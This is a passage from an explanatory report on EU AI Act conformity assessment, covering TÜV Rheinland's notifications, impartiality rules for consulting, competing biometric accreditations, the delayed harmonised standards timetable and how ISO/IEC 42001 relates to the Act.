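Each notification covers a single company, so the TÜV Rheinland group as a whole cannot use the shortcut. The clearest candidate is TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH. TÜV Rheinland announced this company's notification under the Medical Device Regulation before that regulation replaced the older directives, and later announced its notification under the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples from the body. Both regulations are listed in Section A.

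The group's product page advertises combined assessments for radio equipment but doesn't name the company that would carry them out. Customers with radio equipment, lifts or other Section A products should look up the relevant entry in NANDO, because a medical notification doesn't entitle LGA Products to assess the AI in a lift.

The group's most recently announced notification does not help it become a notified body for AI. In April 2025, TÜV Rheinland reported in *New Machinery Regulation* that it had become a notified body under that regulation. Machinery was then in Section A, and the notification looked like a step towards AI work, but legislators have since moved machinery to Section B, so Article 43(3) no longer covers it. Annex XIV has no machinery code either, and its product codes start at 0102 because machinery was point 1 of the list.

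The machinery notification is still useful because the Machinery Regulation itself requires a notified body for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and for machines with such systems built in. TÜV Rheinland can do that work without being designated under the AI Act.

### Consulting and independence

Under Article 31(5), a notified body, its top management and the staff who carry out assessments may not take a direct part in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independence of judgement, a rule that applies in particular to consultancy services.

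One TÜV Rheinland company sells the AI Fitness Check and another holds the medical notifications. This separation removes the most obvious breach of Article 31(5), whose wording doesn't extend to every sister company. But the companies still share a commercial interest, because a group that has charged a client for a compliance programme has a reason to want that programme to pass. Article 31(6) requires a notified body to have documented structures and procedures that protect its impartiality, and the notifying authority has to judge whether they are good enough.

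Medical device law is stricter, because Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation also bars a notified body from having links to an organisation that advises the manufacturer on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the device under assessment. A manufacturer that wants LGA Products to certify its imaging device should assume that TÜV Rheinland Consulting can't help design that device's AI controls. The annex does allow general training that isn't tailored to one client.

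For voluntary certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation standards limit how consultancy and certification can be combined. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, treats consultancy by a related company as a significant threat to impartiality. It recognises one remedy, which is to wait at least two years after the consultancy ends before certifying the client. This wait could affect which consultant a company hires if it needs the certificate for a tender next spring.

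Before signing a consulting contract, a client should ask:

- Which company will advise us, and which one would later assess or certify the system?
- Do the two companies share any managers or technical staff?
- Will the certifying company confirm in writing that this advice doesn't rule it out, or tell us how long we would have to wait?
- If the product division reviews our documentation in advance, will it only point out gaps, or also propose how to close them?

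The last question matters because an assessor can tell a client that its bias tests are inadequate, but it can't design better ones and then approve them. A client that can't get clear answers can buy its consulting elsewhere.

### DEKRA and BSI

Two competitors have announced accreditation for biometric AI. DEKRA (2026), a German testing group, announced on 10 March that the Dutch accreditation council RvA had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the three types that now have AIB codes. Two weeks later BSI (2026), a British company, reported a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same types.

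DEKRA describes itself as authorised to carry out conformity assessments, which goes further than accreditation allows. DEKRA and BSI would both still need a notifying authority to designate and notify them before their certificates count under the Act. BSI's announcement doesn't mention designation. Even so, an accreditation certificate shortens the objection period to two weeks, and TÜV Rheinland doesn't appear to have announced anything comparable.

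The lead may not be worth much. Commercial assessors have no role in systems for police and immigration authorities, and the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. For the remaining systems, demand for outside assessors will be greatest until the harmonised standards are available. Given TÜV Rheinland's medical business, AI in medical devices looks like the larger market for the company.

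### The medical device reform

That market may not stay under the AI Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that would move both device regulations from Section A to Section B. The legislators have since moved machinery to Section B, but the 2026 amendment left the device regulations in Section A. If Parliament and the Council accept the proposal, AI requirements for devices will have to come through device law.

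Supporters of the reform want to end overlapping rules. A device maker already has to manage risks, run a quality system and, for most devices with serious risks, submit its documentation to a notified body. The AI Act adds a second set of requirements on many of the same subjects. The legislators accepted a similar argument for machinery, and in recital 42 they gave possible overlaps and the need for simpler rules as reasons for the move.

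The TÜV companies object that medical device law contains little that could replace the Act's requirements. Of the product laws that TÜV AI.Lab examined, only the one on machinery had AI-specific requirements. General duties to manage risk can cover a diagnostic model that performs worse for some groups of patients, but they don't specify how a manufacturer should examine its training data for that problem. The objection is much weaker if new AI requirements for devices take effect on the day the old ones stop applying. If there were a gap, patients would have less protection during it than the current Act provides for.

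The TÜV companies also have a commercial stake, though it is smaller than it may seem. LGA Products would still assess devices, including their AI, under its medical notifications, but would no longer need an AI Act designation to do so. None of the three notifications TÜV Rheinland has announced (medical devices, in vitro diagnostics and machinery) would then let it use the shortcut in Article 43(3). To become a notified body under the AI Act, the group would have to rely on another Section A product, such as radio equipment or lifts, or apply for biometrics.

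## Harmonised standards: their timetable and what can be assessed without them

A notified body needs criteria for assessing AI systems as well as a designation. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and its training data to be sufficiently representative, but it doesn't specify how to measure either. Harmonised standards should supply that detail. As of early December 2026, only one has legal effect, and it covers the provider's quality management system rather than the AI itself.

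### How a standard gains legal effect

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Their members are national bodies such as DIN in Germany. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains the process, and the quality management standard, EN 18286, is so far the only one to have completed it:

1. The European Commission requests standards. It did this for AI in May 2023 and replaced the request in June 2025.
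2. Experts in JTC 21 draft the text.
3. National bodies open the draft to public enquiry. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, gives the dates for EN 18286 as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in an online catalogue.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026.
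6. The Commission reviews the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records this step for 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to prove another way that its system meets the Act, and risks an authority disagreeing.

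The Commission can refuse the reference. According to its *General FAQ*, it reviews the substance of each AI standard and approves the reference only if the text accurately reflects the law. It hires outside consultants to check the suitability of some other standards, but decided to check those for the AI Act itself.

The word "harmonised" can mislead buyers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called the standard harmonised on 30 July, eleven weeks before it had any legal effect. A customer who reads that a system follows a harmonised standard should therefore ask for the Official Journal reference. Annex ZA of each standard lists the requirements the standard aims to cover, and the presumption of conformity extends only to those. The Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, while EN 18286 concerns Article 17, so a provider that wants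 to rely on it should also read the implementing decision.

### Status in late 2026

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 35 JTC 21 documents under development in July 2026. The table shows those closest to the Commission's request, and "prEN" marks a draft. The dates for drafts come from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* and *prEN 18229-1*, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026).

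| Number | Subject | Article of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026, publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229, several parts | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | Part 1: enquiry opened 28 May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
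| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 | In development |

It is harder to tell which standard will cover accuracy and robustness, the rest of Article 15. The Commission requested standards on both. An older Portail Qualité sheet assigns them to part 2 of prEN 18229, but in the July version part 2 is about transparency, and the major projects listed include no general standard for them.

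The data standards look furthest behind. *Artificial Intelligence*, DIN's project page for prEN 18284, gives a start date of September 2024 but no enquiry dates. prEN 18284 is probably the most important standard for the CV-screening tool in the earlier illustration, which was trained on six years of hiring decisions.

### The missed deadlines

The original request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) says that they expected to finish in 2026. The Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025 in the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which it adopted ten weeks before that date. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too. Slides on the website of the Council of the European Union give the new deadline as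 August 2026, but the request itself gives 31 August 2025.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six delayed drafts to a small drafting group and decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Where a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. The catalogue entry for EN 18286 suggests that this standard went through the formal vote anyway.

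The planned dates for the risk management and logging standards fall outside that target and after 28 February 2027, when the Commission's request expires. The Commission replaced the first request when the work ran late, and it will presumably have to extend or replace this one too.

Working faster also makes the process less open. All ongoing projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Outsiders therefore see a draft only when it reaches enquiry. In January 2025 a complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, according to a document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in this work,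 as announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to reform the whole standardisation system. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of the advocacy group OpenForum Europe. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, so it is unlikely to speed up the current AI drafts.

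### How many months are left

On 5 December 2026, providers have just under 12 months until the rules for Annex III systems apply on 2 December 2027, and just under 20 months until the rules for products apply on 2 August 2028. They have less time to work with a standard that gives them legal protection. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the next two take equally long after their planned publication, the timetable looks like this:

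| Standard | Official Journal reference | Months until 2 December 2027 | Months until 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 14 October 2026 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | End of June 2027 (estimate) | 5 | 13 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | End of August 2027 (estimate) | 3 | 11 |

A provider that starts from the published text, before the Commission has accepted it, gains three months in each case. Even then, the maker of a hiring tool has about eight months for risk management and six for logging.

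The estimates may be optimistic. DIN (2026) took German comments on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, which leaves less than five months to deal with them before the planned publication date. EN 18286 took almost six months to go from the end of its enquiry to adoption. Product manufacturers have more time, though a medical device manufacturer may need to freeze a design long before August 2028 so that its notified body has time to examine it.

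### What late standards change for an assessor

In biometrics, a provider can avoid an outside assessor only by applying the standards in full. Applying EN 18286 alone doesn't qualify a provider for internal control, because it doesn't cover the requirements for the system in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission can also publish a standard's reference with a restriction, for instance if it considers one part of the standard too weak. The provider then needs an outside assessment for the restricted part.

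For products, a single missing standard can rule out self-assessment. Suppose a toy contains a high-risk AI system, and toy safety law lets the manufacturer carry out its own assessment because it has followed the harmonised toy standards. If the dataset standard is still missing in August 2028 and no common specification has replaced it, the AI requirements aren't fully covered, so the manufacturer needs a notified body even if its AI is well designed.

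If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. It is not known to have adopted any for high-risk systems. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether the delay is due to technical complexity. In its own request for standards, the Commission described the subject matter as "technically complex and novel", which supports giving JTC 21 more time. But the fixed application dates favour acting soon, because specifications that arrive in late 2027 would be of little use to anyone launching a biometric system that winter.

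Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies but leave them without agreed criteria for doing it. An assessor can still examine a system directly against the Act, using its own test methods or those of a group such as TÜV AI.Lab. Two assessors might then reach different conclusions about the same face recognition system because one tests it on a wider range of skin tones or accepts a higher error rate. Until the standards are available, a provider should ask for the test plan and pass criteria before signing a contract.

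The finished standards will reduce this problem but won't remove it. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any acceptable levels. An assessor will still have to judge whether, for example, a provider's limit for missed tumours is reasonable.

### What a gap analysis can use in the meantime

An assessment has to start with the text of the Act, which is binding, whereas the standards only describe ways to comply with it. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical file, is fairly detailed. The Commission's guidelines help mainly with classification. Consultants can now use EN 18286 itself for the quality management system. A company that doesn't want to buy a standard can try an access-to-documents request, since the Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised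 standards.

Drafts are useful once they have reached enquiry. DIN sells the German and English version of the risk management draft from 173.40 euros, and its table of contents already shows what evidence to expect. For the CV tool, the company would need:

- a risk management plan and a risk management file
- criteria for acceptable risk, including risks to applicants' fundamental rights
- a test plan and test reports
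- an evaluation of the risks that remain after all controls
- a procedure for collecting and reviewing information once the tool is in use

The draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. A gap report that uses it should list gaps against the Act separately from gaps against the draft. Clients should be sceptical of any consultant who offers a check against "the coming standard" for a subject whose draft hasn't reached enquiry, such as datasets.

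### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, is the most established of these benchmarks. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the impact on people, run internal audits and keep improving its management system. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard and decide which activities the system covers. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate that covers its customer chatbot but not its CV-screening tool.

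EN 18286 applies only to providers of AI systems and is designed for compliance with the Act. Smith points out that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act, which is a product safety law. The provider's procedures must cover everything from design and data management to monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must lead to a system that meets the requirements. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether the organisation manages its AI as that standard requires, and can issue a certificate without establishing that any particular product complies with Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

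The two standards overlap. CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18286* (2025) includes an annex that compares it with ISO/IEC 42001 and another that compares it with the general quality standard ISO 9001. A certified company can use these tables to see which procedures it can keep. But under the Commission's request, harmonised standards should not be based on international standards unless those are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, so a company shouldn't expect the ISO text to be accepted as it stands.

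A European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 may soon add to the confusion. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives a planned publication date of 11 January 2028 but shows no link to the AI Act. "EN" on a future certificate would therefore not mean that the certificate gives a presumption of conformity.

### Whether to start before the standards are finished

Some companies reasonably argue for waiting, because a company that pays for an assessment against drafts may have to pay again when the text changes. The structure of the drafts has already changed. The May 2026 version of the risk management standard refers to part 1 of prEN 18229 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, while the July data sheet gives each subject its own part. A report that matched a company's documents to the old structure would need revision. Publication doesn't end the problem, because a standard that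 skips the formal vote will soon have a second version.

Most of the evidence carries over to a new standard, because the Act requires records of where the data came from, test results and a risk file, whichever clause of the standard covers them. A new standard mainly changes how a company has to present this material and which measurements it has to report. Test results are a partial exception, since the standard may require a different error measure. A company that has kept the test data and the system's raw outputs can usually calculate the new figure without repeating the whole test, but one that kept only a summary may have to repeat the test.

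The reply makes a convincing case for collecting evidence, but a much weaker one for buying a certificate. TÜV SÜD's voluntary Attestation of Conformity, for example, does not give a provider the right to put the CE mark on an AI system. For a high-risk system, that right depends on the conformity assessment under Article 43 and the provider's own EU declaration of conformity. The maker of a CV tool must complete both whether or not it buys the attestation, and can do so without TÜV SÜD. A chatbot that isn't high-risk gets no CE mark under the AI Act.

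An attestation can still help in a tender, or reassure a customer who wants an outside opinion. The buyer should ask whether the price includes an update once the standards are final. A company with a limited budget will probably benefit more from spending on its data records and tests first.
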